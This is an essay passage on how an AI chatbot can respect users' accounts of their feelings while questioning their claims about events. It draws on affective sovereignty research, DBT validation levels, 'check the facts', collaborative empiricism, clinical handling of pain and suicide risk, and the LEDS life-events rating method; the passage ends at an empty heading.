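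How much harm a mistake could do matters too, as Sakakibara says. Doubting a headache that turns out to be a haemorrhage can be fatal, while examining a harmless one takes an hour or so. A listener should therefore need much stronger evidence before dismissing a headache than before doubting a claim to royal blood.

An AI will often fail the first of Sakakibara's conditions, because it has usually inferred the user's mental state from the message it is judging. Suppose it classes the employee as anxious because she says she is about to lose her job, and then doubts her claim because she is anxious. This reasoning is circular, and the AI has learned nothing about her employer. The consultant in Munich came close to the same mistake when he treated the young man's claim as a sign of psychosis, since psychosis would then have been a reason to disbelieve the claim.

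If the employee mentions that she has an anxiety disorder, the AI has independent evidence only about people with that disorder. If she adds that she expected to be fired from each of her last four jobs and never was, it also has evidence about her own forecasts, which would justify trusting her current one even less. Neither fact is a reason to doubt her report that her name is missing from the invitation.

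The critics' defence of psychiatry also depends on checks that an AI usually can't make. A psychiatrist's initial doubt does little damage if somebody then phones the family and sees the patient again. An AI that doubts a user can ask her questions, but it can't phone her manager, and she may never come back. It may therefore have no chance to correct its first impression, so it has more reason than a psychiatrist to leave a doubtful question open.

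### How a correction can create the error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how people can be mistaken about themselves with the example of Kate, whose therapist wrongly convinces her that she distrusts her mother. The example also shows how a correction can do harm. If asked before the session, Kate would presumably have said, correctly, that she trusted her mother, but the therapist's correction left her with a false belief.

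The therapist will find it hard to discover his mistake. If he asks Kate next week how she feels about her mother, she will agree with him, and he may take this as confirmation. O'Reilly also came to agree with his colleagues when they told him he had been angry in a meeting, and they were probably right. Someone who saw only the agreement couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The distrust might even become real. Kate may start rereading her mother's texts for hidden motives and stop confiding in her, until she no longer trusts her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that taking yourself to believe something can amount to believing it. Trust probably doesn't work that way, since it depends so much on how people behave. But if an AI tells the woman with the ring that she is really jealous of her sister, she could start looking for evidence of jealousy,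 which most sisters could find.

Experiments suggest that people adopt false information about their own feelings. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men photographs of women while playing a recording that the men believed was their own heartbeat. He changed its speed for some of the photographs, and the men tended to rate those women as more attractive. They may have misjudged their own attraction. Or, believing that their hearts had reacted, they may have looked again and found more to like, in which case the false feedback changed their feelings as well as their reports.

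In a 2011 study by Harald Merckelbach and colleagues, students rated how much various psychological symptoms troubled them. The researchers secretly raised some of the ratings, then asked the students to explain them. Most didn't notice the change. When they rated the same symptoms again later, those who had missed it tended to give higher ratings than they had at first, even though nobody had argued with them or claimed to know better.

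*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to an AI's situation. Participants received feedback from a sensor that measured electrical activity in their skin. The researchers varied whether the system described the readings as signs of stress or of something more positive, such as engagement, and participants judged their own emotions differently as a result. Some set their own judgment aside because they assumed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

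All three experiments gave people hard-to-check information about a heartbeat, a past answer or a skin reading. A chatbot's remark that "you sound more hurt than angry" isn't backed by such a measurement, so people may find it easier to reject. But the chatbot also writes fluently and refers to details of their lives, which may make the remark more convincing. The experiments also provide little evidence about how long such effects last or whether they extend to strong feelings. A woman shaking with rage is presumably harder to sway than a student deciding whether to rate a mild symptom a one or a two.

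Sympathy doesn't prevent this, and the therapist in Kate's case may well have been kind. Spencer and Broome (2023), in *The epistemic harms of empathy in phenomenological psychopathology*, criticise a tradition in which psychiatrists try to understand a patient's inner life through empathy, partly because they can get it wrong and treat the patient for an experience she isn't having.

Goffin and Archer (2025), in *Don't go reading my emotions*, identify two harms that emotion-reading AI may cause. One is alienation from one's own emotions. Someone who keeps checking her feelings against a machine's labels could come to see those feelings as if they were a stranger's. The other is emotional imperialism, in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treats that group's norms as deviant and inferior. The term comes from earlier work by Archer and Matheson,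 including *Emotional Imperialism*. An AI could do this without mislabelling anyone's feelings. If it had learned mostly from people who expect mourners to return to work within a fortnight, it might correctly recognise a widow's grief and still tell her it had gone on too long.

Goffin and Archer also grant that such systems can help people recognise and regulate their emotions. A user who says she never knows what she is feeling might welcome a suggestion. An AI could ask her whether "hurt" is closer than "angry" and leave her free to say no.

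### Affective sovereignty

Several writers want a general rule about whose account of a person's feelings is final. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim (2026) describes an automated system that rejected a job candidate after scoring her "enthusiasm" as low in a video interview. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she could not challenge the score. Kim proposes "affective sovereignty", the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions.

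He builds this into the quantity that an emotion-reading system is designed to minimise. It combines the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions with a penalty for contradicting what the user says about her own feelings and another for manipulating those feelings. When the system is unsure, asking the user usually keeps the total lowest.

With simulated users, the share of cases in which the system contradicted the user fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, and the rate at which it repeated a corrected mistake fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. The improvement is hard to judge because the system also left about 70% of decisions to the user. If the original system always gave an answer and the score counts every decision, leaving a random 70% of decisions to the user would have cut contradictions to about 10%, below the reported 14.1%. If the score counts only the cases in which the system answered, it did learn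 when to leave a decision to the user. Kim had not yet run the planned study with 48 people.

Kim bases the right on ethics. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to derive it from the limits of measurement. He defines the meaning of an emotional message as the distribution of labels that readers would give it under fixed instructions. One way to measure how divided they are is

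D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of readers choosing a label. D is the chance that two readers picked at random would choose different labels. If half of all readers would call the woman's message "angry" and half "hurt", D is 0.5.

With only a few readers, the estimate of D is too low on average. If two people read her message, they will agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.5. The average is 0.25, half the true value. More readers reduce this error, and with five the average rises to 0.4. Readers remain split between "angry" and "hurt" however many take part, and an AI that answers "angry" with 94% confidence hasn't removed that disagreement.

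Inoshita then adds the premise that if a system can't in principle recover something, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative answer. He argues that the person who has the emotion should have the final say because she knows the most about its context. Her authority is procedural, like that of a patient who decides about her own treatment, and he doesn't claim that she is infallible.

His point about confidence is sound, but the rest of the argument is weaker. By his own definition, one could measure the distribution to any accuracy with enough readers. They would still disagree, but the disagreement could be measured, so the premise probably doesn't apply. A more serious problem is that the distribution describes readers rather than the user. Readers could be evenly split over whether a woman is furious when she knows she is, or unanimous that a man is happy when he has written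 something cheerful to hide his misery. The user has authority because she has better access to her own life, and that argument works without the statistics.

Inoshita also accepts that a system might have some authority in cases where readers hardly disagree. Kim objects to this in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*. He grants that people may rely on a very reliable system for a narrow task, and even let it take limited action, but he denies that accuracy gives it the authority to decide what someone's emotions mean. Kim's view seems the better foundation for protecting people from having labels imposed on them, though it doesn't show that their own labels are accurate.

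### Whether users' accounts of events get the same protection

Affective sovereignty covers what a person feels and what the feeling means to her, but it would be strange to extend it to events. The employee may be the final interpreter of her terror, but not of her manager's plans, which the manager has a better claim to interpret. Affective sovereignty also doesn't settle whether her terror fits her situation, since that depends partly on those plans.

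Some sentences report a feeling and also make a claim about someone else. "I feel betrayed by my sister" both describes the speaker's feeling and accuses the sister of something. An AI that respected affective sovereignty would accept that the speaker feels betrayed, and could still ask what the sister had promised. Kim's penalty for contradicting a self-report would have to be small for such questions, or the system would learn to endorse the accusation to avoid disputing the feeling.

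Dale and Gubka argue in *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice* that software which reads faces can't assess whether an emotion is apt, even if it identifies the emotion reliably, and that aptness matters to how people ought to treat someone. A company that detects anger in an employee and doesn't ask what happened may punish her for being angry at real mistreatment. A chatbot has an advantage over this software because the user can tell it what she is angry about, but it loses that advantage if it attends only to the feeling and treats the events as irrelevant.

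The objection to testimonial injustice also applies to reports of events. Fricker's driver was telling the officer who owned the car, which is a plain fact. But the protection is of a different kind. A listener shouldn't let prejudice lead them to give an account less credit than the evidence warrants, but they may still check it and conclude that it is wrong.

Deferring to one person's account can also mean overriding someone else's. Kidd and colleagues discuss J.N., a woman with psychosis. Clinicians wrongly dismissed her fears about her husband's fidelity as delusional, partly because they gave too much credit to her husband, who told them that her accusations were delusions. If such a husband asked an AI how to cope with his wife's paranoia, and the AI deferred fully to his story because he was its user, it would help him silence her and so take part in an injustice to someone who never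 got to speak.

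## How clinicians accept a feeling and question its grounds

Therapists also hear one side of most quarrels, and they must respond without waiting to hear the other. Several kinds of therapy therefore teach them to take a patient's fear or anger seriously while leaving open whether the patient is right about its cause. The best-known method comes from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who were repeatedly suicidal. "Dialectical" refers to the balance a therapist tries to strike between accepting patients as they are and helping them change.

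### Six levels of validation

In DBT, therapists show acceptance mostly through validation, telling a person that their response makes sense given their history or circumstances. They can do this without agreeing with the person. In its guidance on treating personality disorder, NHS Scotland advises therapists to help patients separate an experience from the reasons they give for it, the conclusions they draw from it and what they do about it. The therapist acknowledges the patient's beliefs and emotions, then explores where they came from and what follows from them.

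Linehan distinguishes six levels of validation. Suppose the anxious employee has told her therapist that she lost her last job without warning and that her firm has just announced cuts.

| Level | What the therapist does | A possible reply to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | "Go on. When did you see the invitation?" |
| 2 | Reflects back what she said, without judging it | "Your name isn't there, and you're terrified of being fired." |
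| 3 | Puts into words something she hasn't said | "I wonder if you're worried about your visa too." |
| 4 | Explains her response by her past | "You lost your last job out of the blue, so this was bound to scare you." |
| 5 | Explains her response by the present facts | "Your firm is cutting jobs. Most people would be frightened." |
| 6 | Treats her as an equal | "I'd be checking my inbox every five minutes." |

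The level 6 reply is awkward coming from an AI, which has never waited for a manager's email. Level 3 is a guess about what someone else is thinking or feeling, and the studies of emotion labels showed that such guesses are often wrong.

In *Levels of Validation*, a short talk, Linehan calls level 4 "super easy" because everything has a cause. But even an unfounded fear has a cause, so a level 4 reply can't show that an emotion fits the present facts. The therapist vouches for the emotion only at level 5, and to do that honestly, the therapist must know those facts or have good reason to believe the patient's account of them.

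Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* (2023) describes a gay veteran who had to hide his sexuality while serving in the US military. Years later he still hid it from his doctors because he feared losing his veterans' benefits. His fear made sense given his past, but he was mistaken about the present. His therapist could tell because the rules on benefits are public, but the reason a friend hasn't replied for four days can't be looked up in the same way.

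The two levels are easy to confuse in conversation. "Your fear makes complete sense" could mean that the employee's history explains her fear or that her job really is in danger, and a frightened person will probably hear the second. According to Psychiatric Times, DBT therapists learn to validate at the highest level possible. This is sensible when the therapist knows the situation well, but an AI that has seen only one message could easily take it as a reason to say "anyone would be terrified" before establishing whether the fear is warranted.

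In slides for clinicians, Pilcher (2022) tells them never to validate the invalid, but says they may occasionally invalidate it if they also validate the underlying emotion or goal. In *Validation*, Bell says clinicians can validate even a misappraisal, though this is trickier and takes a different approach.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because clinicians use "valid" in two senses. NHS Scotland describes a patient called Bill, whose friend didn't phone as promised. Bill decided that the friend no longer liked him, and cut himself because he thought nothing else would reduce his anger. NHS Scotland calls that last judgement valid but probably incorrect, so "valid" here must mean understandable. In Pilcher's rule, the word has to mean something closer to "supported by the facts". Bill's therapist respects both senses when she tells him that anyone would feel angry and let down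 "if they thought their friend had snubbed them". With the "if", she accepts his anger without agreeing that his friend snubbed him.

Therapists can also be too slow to reach level 5. An article in Psychiatric Times describes a hypothetical Black patient who is scared by police killings of people who look like them and says they can't go anywhere near police. A therapist trained to look for distorted thoughts might ask whether the patient's own life has ever been threatened. The question implies that the fear is a mistake, though the patient may understand the danger better than the therapist does. The article recommends replying, "Of course you are scared. How could you feel any other way?" The first sentence seems right, but the second claims more than the facts support, since people in the same position are afraid to different degrees. It also makes it harder to ask later whether avoiding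 the police altogether is keeping the patient safe.

### Experiments on validation

Linehan's theory predicts that validation calms people and that invalidation, or telling them their response is wrong, upsets them further. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti tested this in 2011 by giving students stressful maths problems along with validating or invalidating feedback. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. Invalidated students felt worse as the session went on, and their heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose. Validated students reported no significant change in how bad they felt. Their heart rate fell, and their skin conductance rose less steeply.

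With only those two groups, the difference could mean that validation helps, that invalidation harms, or both. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a third group in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. They gave ninety healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. After each round, some volunteers told the experimenter how they felt and heard replies such as "lots of people have said that they felt that way". Others heard that nobody else had felt that way, or that they shouldn't be so stressed. The third group described their feelings on an online form and got no reply.

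Volunteers whose feelings were invalidated felt less safe, and their heart rate rose relative to both the validated group and the group that got no reply. Eight of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again were in the invalidated group. Validated volunteers did no better than those who got no reply, and their skin conductance was higher, perhaps because talking to an experimenter is itself arousing. An AI might conclude that avoiding invalidation matters more than repeatedly validating people's feelings. But these volunteers had no history of psychological disorder, and someone filling in a form doesn't expect an answer, whereas someone writing to a chatbot does.

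*The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020), a report from Ohio State University, covers three experiments in which 307 students described a time they had been intensely angry, for example with a roommate or an unfaithful partner. Experimenters replied with either a validating remark, such as "Of course you'd be angry about that", or the question "Why would that make you so angry?" Positive feelings recovered in the validated students but not in the others, while negative feelings did not differ significantly between the groups.

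Kuo and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on the emotion. They had 126 students in Toronto listen to two stories, each about two minutes long, and imagine the events happening to them. In one, the student's mother rejects them over poor exam marks. In the other, they make serious social mistakes in a job interview. After each story, the students rated twelve emotions and received a computer message that either 90% or only 10% of others had responded similarly on their strongest emotion. Every student received both messages, one after each story. Throughout, the students moved a dial to show how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

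Among students who had more difficulty managing their emotions, the 90% message raised positive feeling more when their strongest emotion was shame or sadness, and less when it was fear. Kuo and colleagues suggest that shame eases when people learn that others share it, while hearing that others are afraid too may seem to confirm the threat. If so, telling the employee that most people would be frightened could make her more frightened. The study provides little evidence about anger, which was the strongest emotion for only eight of the students who got the 90% message.

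After the 10% message, which was supposed to upset people, the average dial reading rose from 4.34 during the story to 5.46, higher than before the experiment began. After the 90% message it barely moved, from 4.07 to 4.21. Kuo and colleagues propose that the students were relieved the story had ended or that the message surprised them. But relief should have followed both messages. Some students may have taken the 10% figure as good news, reasoning that if so few people felt that ashamed, the interview couldn't have gone so badly. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had no group without feedback and didn't test the two messages directly against each other.

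The percentages are about how common a feeling is, which is different from whether it fits the facts. If everyone in an audience believes a false rumour of a fire, 90% of them may be terrified when there is nothing to fear. Other people's responses to the same facts can still be some evidence of whether a feeling fits, but only if the figures are real, and these weren't. Before the 90% message, the most common answer was "tense", which 21 of the 126 students rated highest. An AI that writes "most people would feel this way" is also making a factual claim and should have some basis for it.

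None of these experiments compared validating an emotion that fitted the situation with validating one that didn't. Frustration with an impossible arithmetic task is fitting. The Ohio State experimenters told students "of course you'd be angry" after hearing only their side, so they couldn't know whether the anger was fitting. Jennifer Cheavens, the study's senior author, says that people who feel understood can take in feedback on how they might change. That may be true, and it is much of the argument for validating before questioning, but the experiments measured mood and didn't test whether anyone changed a mistaken belief.

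### Checking the facts

DBT also teaches patients to question their own emotions. Linehan's (2015) patient handouts, *Emotion Regulation Skills*, include an exercise called "check the facts". It covers both how thoughts about an event can cause an emotion and how an emotion can change those thoughts. Linehan warns against mistakes such as "If I'm afraid, there must be danger."

The exercise has six questions, which the employee could answer like this:

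1. **What emotion do I want to change?** Terror. On a related worksheet Linehan has patients rate intensity from 0 to 100, and the employee puts hers at 90.
2. **What event prompted it?** Linehan wants only what the person observed through the senses, without judgments or absolutes. "They left me off" becomes "my name is not on the invitation to Thursday's meeting".
3. **What are my interpretations?** She has assumed that her employer means to fire her. She now has to think of others. The organiser may have used an old list, or the meeting may concern a project she isn't on.
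4. **Am I assuming a threat?** She names it as dismissal, estimates its probability and lists other possible outcomes. She might say one in four, and notice that her message had made it sound certain.
5. **What's the catastrophe?** She imagines losing the job and coping well. That could mean looking for another employer who would sponsor her visa. Imagining this doesn't make dismissal less likely, but if she starts looking, she may have less to lose.
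6. **Does the emotion, or its intensity, fit the facts?** To answer, she consults Linehan's list of what each emotion fits.

The list also covers disgust and love. The other emotions are these:

| Emotion | Facts that it fits, according to Linehan |
|---|---|
| Fear | A threat to the life, health or well-being of you or someone you care about |
| Anger | A blocked goal or interrupted activity; an attack, insult or threat to you, someone you care about or your group |
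| Sadness | A permanent loss, or things not being as you wanted or expected |
| Jealousy | A danger of losing a relationship or object that matters greatly to you |
| Envy | Someone else having what you want or need and don't have |
| Shame | The prospect that people you care about would reject you if they knew something about you |
| Guilt | Having acted against your own values |

By this standard, the employee's fear fits if her job is at risk, because losing it would threaten her well-being. Most of the entries are easy to satisfy. Things are rarely exactly as people want them, so some sadness nearly always fits. Anger needs only a blocked goal, whereas Szanto and Tietjen hold that it fits only when someone has committed an offence. The woman who wanted to keep her mother's ring could meet Linehan's standard for anger even if her sister had every right to sell it. Guilt depends on the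 person's own values, so by this standard a landlord with no scruples about evictions has nothing to feel guilty about. Philosophers who think that fit depends on the emotion's object would find this hard to accept.

Whether an emotion fits therefore depends largely on its intensity. Linehan's example is that irritation fits when another driver cuts in front of you, but road rage doesn't. She holds that three things justify an emotion's intensity and duration: how likely the expected outcomes are, how important they are, and how effective the emotion is in the person's life now. The third concerns usefulness rather than fit, but Linehan has good reason to include it, since her patients want to know what to do about an emotion as well as whether it is accurate.

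The patient's next step depends on the answer. If the facts are the problem, she tries to solve it. If the emotion doesn't fit the facts, or acting on it wouldn't help, Linehan recommends "opposite action", which means doing the opposite of what she feels like doing. Fear makes people want to avoid things, so the opposite action is to approach them. An AI can suggest that the employee ask her manager about the meeting without first deciding whether her fear fits the facts, because asking is a sensible first step if she is in danger and opposite action if she isn't.

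The routes often call for different actions, so a wrong answer to question 6 can do harm. The opposite actions for anger include being kind to the other person and imagining "really good reasons" for what happened, which would be bad advice for someone whose partner is stealing from her. Psychiatric Times warns that sending a Black patient to spend more time around police to overcome fear could put the patient in real danger.

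The exercise can't guarantee a right answer, because the employee is still frightened when she answers the six questions. Her estimate of one in four may also come from the fear. She can't ignore her own reaction the way researchers deliberately ignore a person's reaction when they rate contextual threat. But the questions separate what she saw from what she concluded, so she can see which missing fact to look for.

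### Testing an interpretation together

Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, relies on a similar idea that he called collaborative empiricism. Therapist and patient treat the patient's interpretation as a hypothesis, work out what they would expect to see if it were true and if it were false, and then check. The patient knows the details of her own life, and the therapist knows common ways people misjudge situations like hers.

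In the conversation with Bill, the therapist validates his anger, then asks how he knew for sure that his friend had deliberately let him down. Bill answers, "what else could it mean?" She asks him to suggest alternatives, and he says the friend might have run out of credit or lost his phone. She says "possibly", adds that they can't be sure without more information, and mentions that many people have let Bill down before.

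By asking Bill for other explanations, the therapist gets them from the person who knows whether this friend is always losing his phone. If she had simply told him that his friend had probably lost his phone, she might have been wrong, and Bill would have had only her word for it. But a question can also be a disguised correction, like the one about whether the patient's own life had been threatened. One test is whether the therapist would accept either answer. Even Bill's therapist explores only innocent explanations, and finding two of them doesn't make rejection unlikely. To inquire more fully, she would also ask what Bill would expect to see if the friend really were dropping him.

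They would then need a test, such as Bill phoning the friend. Writing the prediction down first helps, because people can reinterpret almost any result afterwards. Participants in LaFreniere and Newman's study did this with their worries.

The employee can run such a test by asking her manager, "Should I be at Thursday's meeting?" Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 employees find their names missing and 25 of them are in danger of dismissal. The manager replies "Sorry, my mistake, I'll add you" to 60 of the 75 who are safe. He also says it to 10 of the 25 who are in danger, because he doesn't want them to find out yet. Of the 70 employees who get this reply, 10 are in danger, so the chance that any one of them is in danger has fallen from 25% to about 14%. He tells the other 30 that they needn't come. Fifteen of them are in danger, so their chance has risen to 50%.

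The test can therefore make things look worse as well as better, which gives the employee a reason to trust it, but it can't give her certainty. If she asks her manager again every morning, she will learn less from each answer, and her manager may start to wonder what is wrong.

Some interpretations, such as "Nobody cares about me," are harder to test because they predict hardly anything specific. If a colleague brings the depressed man soup, he can decide that she did it out of pity. A cognitive therapist would first help him find a narrower claim to test, perhaps that his friend will turn down an invitation to meet this week. The friend's answer wouldn't show whether people in general care about him, but he would learn something about the friend.

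### Pain, unusual beliefs and denied suicidal thoughts

Clinicians defer most to patients' reports of pain. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition of pain is the standard one, added a note that clinicians should respect a person's report of an experience as pain. The note is more cautious than the nurse Margo McCaffery's 1968 statement that pain is whatever the person experiencing it says it is, since clinicians can respect a report without treating it as infallible. But the association's definition allows for pain without injury, so a clear scan doesn't refute a patient who says her back hurts.

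The rule requires a doctor to accept that a patient is in pain, but not the patient's explanation of it. If a man with crushing chest pain says that it is only indigestion, a doctor should accept the pain and test his heart. Doctors also commonly make the opposite mistake of seeming to dismiss the pain when they find no disease. Greville-Harris and colleagues point out that patients who are reassured that they have no underlying disease may feel that they haven't been taken seriously, and may describe more symptoms in order to be heard. In a study of back pain that Kuo and colleagues summarise, people whose interviewer validated them reported less pain and frustration afterwards. A doctor can tell a patient both that the scan shows no fracture and that her back clearly hurts.

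When a patient reports an unusual belief, a clinician needs to separate the experience from the patient's explanation of it. Suppose a young man says that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts. A clinician can accept that he hears something and that it frightens him, and can ask when it started, what the voices say and whether he is sleeping, without agreeing that the neighbours are doing it. If he asks whether the clinician believes him, an honest answer might be, "I believe that you hear them and that it's terrifying, but I'm not convinced it's the neighbours." Some clinicians then test the belief with him, as they would any other interpretation.

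Houlders, Bortolotti and Broome (2021), in *Threats to epistemic agency in young people with unusual experiences and beliefs*, share Crichton and colleagues' worry that clinicians will let one such belief discredit everything else a person says. A man who is wrong about his neighbours may still be right that his medication makes him sick or that his landlord has cut off the heating. Houlders and colleagues think young people are especially at risk, because their sense of who they are is still forming and partly depends on what other people say about them. If clinicians keep dismissing what a young man says, he may conclude that he can't trust any of his own experiences. Agreeing with him about the neighbours could also affect his sense of who he is, by encouraging him to see himself as persecuted.

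Clinicians defer least when a patient denies suicidal thoughts. Studies of people who died by suicide have often found that many had denied such thoughts when a clinician last asked. These studies only include people who died, so they can't show what share of denials are false, and most people who say no are presumably telling the truth. But a patient may say no because he is ashamed, fears being sent to hospital or doesn't want anyone to stop him, and he could die if the clinician wrongly believes him.

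A patient who says "I'm not thinking of killing myself" may be describing his present thoughts truthfully, but whether he will stay safe is a prediction, and suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. Clinicians therefore also consider whether he has attempted suicide before, what has happened to him lately, whether he drinks and what means of suicide he has at home. They may agree a plan with him for what he will do and whom he will ring if the thoughts come.

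If the depressed man whose friend hasn't replied tells an AI that he isn't suicidal, it can thank him for answering and still tell him how to reach a crisis line. It needn't call him a liar or keep asking until his answer changes. If he has also written that he is giving his dog away and that everyone will soon be better off, the AI should tell him that these statements are worrying and ask about both directly.

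### What clinicians have that a chat may lack

Bill's therapist could explain why he had jumped to his conclusion because she remembered what he had told her in earlier sessions. She could also see his face, notice a long pause before an answer and compare how he seemed this week with how he seemed last month. A chatbot may have a record of earlier conversations, but its only information about the user is what they typed.

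Clinicians can often read a patient's notes, consult a colleague and, usually with the patient's permission, talk to a relative. Relatives can mislead them, as J.N.'s husband did, so a relative's account is useful mainly for comparison with the patient's. If a patient is in immediate danger, the clinician can send someone to them that night.

Clinicians can also correct their mistakes. NHS Scotland expects that therapists will sometimes invalidate patients without meaning to, and wants them to admit the error as soon as possible and find out how the patient took it. That works because the patient usually comes back, whereas a chatbot's user may not.

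Sometimes words aren't enough, even from a therapist. Psychiatric Times describes someone who sees a stranger's shopping bag split, says "that must be so frustrating" and walks on. It would be kinder to pick up the groceries. A chatbot can offer some practical help too, such as working with the employee on a short message to her manager that doesn't sound like an accusation.

Follow-up is harder to replace, because collaborative empiricism depends on someone reviewing the result. A therapist who has the employee ask her manager about Thursday's meeting will hear the answer the next week, and can help if the employee has taken a curt "fine" as proof that she will lose her job. An AI can invite her to come back with the answer but can't count on it. It should therefore explain, before she talks to her manager, what each reply would and wouldn't show, including that neither a friendly reply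 nor a curt one would settle whether she will keep her job.

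## Judging a situation without the person's reaction to it

The employee can't set her fear aside while she checks the facts. Researchers studying whether bad events cause depression had a similar problem with their participants' judgments. In the 1970s, the sociologist George Brown and his colleague Tirril Harris solved part of it by having other people make those judgments.

Suppose a hundred depressed women and a hundred women without depression each quarrelled with a sister last month, and the quarrels were equally bad. If depression makes events look worse, the depressed women might rate their quarrels at 7 out of 10 on average and the others at 4. A researcher might then conclude that bad quarrels bring on depression, when depression had raised the ratings. People who are ill may also search their past for an explanation, as Beards, Fisher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Threatening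 Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder*. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to hide a real link, these mistakes can create a false one. Brown, Sklair and colleagues (1973) warned in *Life-events and psychiatric disorders Part 1* that poor methods make a positive result more likely.

A checklist of events still depends on people's own judgment, because each person decides what counts as "serious illness in the family". One person may tick it for a broken hip and another for a terminal cancer.

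### The interview and the raters

Brown and Harris decided in advance which events would count in their method, the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule (LEDS). According to *A three factor causal model of depression*, Brown's account of their research on women in Camberwell, in south London, a husband's or child's hospital stay counted only if it was an emergency or lasted at least seven days. A routine overnight stay therefore didn't count, however distressed the woman was.

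An interviewer then asks about each area of the person's life, including health, housing, money, work and relationships. Nicholson, Aybek and colleagues (2016) report in *Life events and escape in conversion disorder* that this takes two to four hours. They helped people date events by reminding them of birthdays and Christmas.

Min, Mazurka and colleagues (2024) describe the remaining steps in *Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults*, a study of 107 people with and without depression. They trained interviewers not to ask how participants saw the events. Research assistants wrote up the interviews as short vignettes and deleted any mention of subjective responses. A team of two to four raters, who did not know which participants were depressed, then scored each event's severity on a five-point scale, using a manual with detailed rules and more than 5,000 examples.

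The raters judge contextual threat, meaning how threatening an event would be to most people with the same circumstances and life history. Kemner, van Haren and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions*, quote Brown and Harris's wording, "what most people would be expected to feel about an event". Raters ignore the person's reported reaction and any later symptoms, but according to Brown they can use everything else they know about the person. They would therefore score a dismissal as more threatening for someone whose visa depends on the job.

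Brown and Harris had raters score each event twice, once for its likely threat on the day it happened and once for the threat that remained about a week later. A child's emergency hospital admission might be terrifying at first but leave little threat a week later if the child has recovered.

Researchers can still record the person's reaction, as long as they keep it separate from their judgment of the situation. Nicholson and colleagues studied 43 patients with conversion disorder, who have symptoms such as paralysis that doctors don't attribute to neurological disease. One old theory is that these patients repress how bad their troubles are. To test it, the researchers needed two scores for each event. A panel scored its severity from the facts, and a separate score recorded how severe the patient had made it sound. These patients rarely played an event down, and did so no more often than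 depressed patients or healthy people.

### How well raters and informants agree

In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of raters agreed on threat with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.78. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would match on 30% of events by chance and actually match on 83%, kappa is (0.83 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.76. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* found a little less agreement on a similar measure, about 0.60 to 0.69 for most kinds of event.

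These figures show that raters apply the rules in much the same way, but not that the vignettes are true. If the woman with the ring never mentions that her sister paid for the funeral, no rater can take that into account, and they may all give the same wrong score.

Asking someone else who knows the person is a better check on the facts. Nicholson and colleagues and Beards and colleagues cite earlier research that found high agreement between LEDS subjects and informants. *Predicting outcome following psychological therapy in IAPT (PROMPT)* reports kappas of 0.7 to 0.9 for agreement between people and their informants on a related questionnaire, which covers events such as deaths, unemployment and serious illness. So people seem to report fairly accurately whether major events happened to them. But some informants may know of an event only because the person told them, and few could say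 whether a friend's reply to the person was unusually late.

In 1981 Tennant, Bebbington and Hurry judged that the reliability and validity of life-event measures were not entirely satisfactory. They also stressed that researchers who define stress as threat must distinguish normal distress from depressive illness. Otherwise, a study might show only that upsetting events cause normal distress.

The method has been most useful for people whose accounts listeners might be quickest to dismiss. Beards and colleagues used the LEDS with 253 people who had recently had a first episode of psychosis and 301 people from the same part of London who had never had one. In the year before they became ill, 48.6% of the patients had experienced at least one event that raters scored as moderately or markedly threatening, compared with 21.5% of the others in the year before their interview. The patients supplied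 the facts, but the raters didn't count the patients' distress about those facts towards the scores.

### The three messages without the feelings

A LEDS team would need much more than the three users wrote, and would delete some of what they did write.

| User | The write-up would leave out | It would keep | The interviewer would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious employee | That she is terrified and expects to be fired; the suggestion that someone "left her off" | Her name is not on the invitation | Who else is on it; whether she usually attends; whether the firm is cutting jobs; how she would manage without the salary |
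| Depressed man | That nobody cares about him; any mention of depression | His friend has not replied for four days | How often they usually write; whether they have quarrelled; whom else he sees |
| Woman with the ring | That she is furious; "behind my back" | Her mother has died; her sister sold the ring and did not tell her | Who owned the ring; what the sisters had agreed; whether their mother had promised it to anyone |

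Without her fear, the employee's message contains little information. If she rarely attends this meeting and the firm is doing well, raters would probably see little or no threat. They would see more if the firm had announced cuts and everyone else on her team had been invited.

Four days of silence might not count as an event. But the LEDS also records difficulties, which Beards and colleagues define as problems lasting at least four weeks. If the man has hardly spoken to anyone since he moved to a new city last year, the interviewer would find that out, and raters could score his isolation as a difficulty. "Nobody cares about me" might then be a fair hint about his life, even if it describes his friend poorly.

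The method works less well for anger, such as the woman's, than for fear and sadness. Contextual threat measures how bad an event is for someone, but anger is warranted only if somebody did wrong. Raters could say with some confidence that most people would be upset to learn that a sister had sold their mother's ring, but people can be just as upset by a sale that the sister had every right to make.

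Deleting the employee's reaction from her account partly prevents her emotion from influencing how raters judge her situation. They never see her terror, though it may still affect which facts she mentions. The interview weakens that influence too, because the interviewer will ask how work has been going, which could bring up Monday's praise even if she wouldn't have thought to mention it.

Thorough questions can uncover important events that medical notes omit. The notes for 38 of Nicholson and colleagues' 43 patients did not mention the events that the researchers considered most relevant to the illness. However, the procedure would not reveal a fact that someone hid even when asked.

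### What the raters miss

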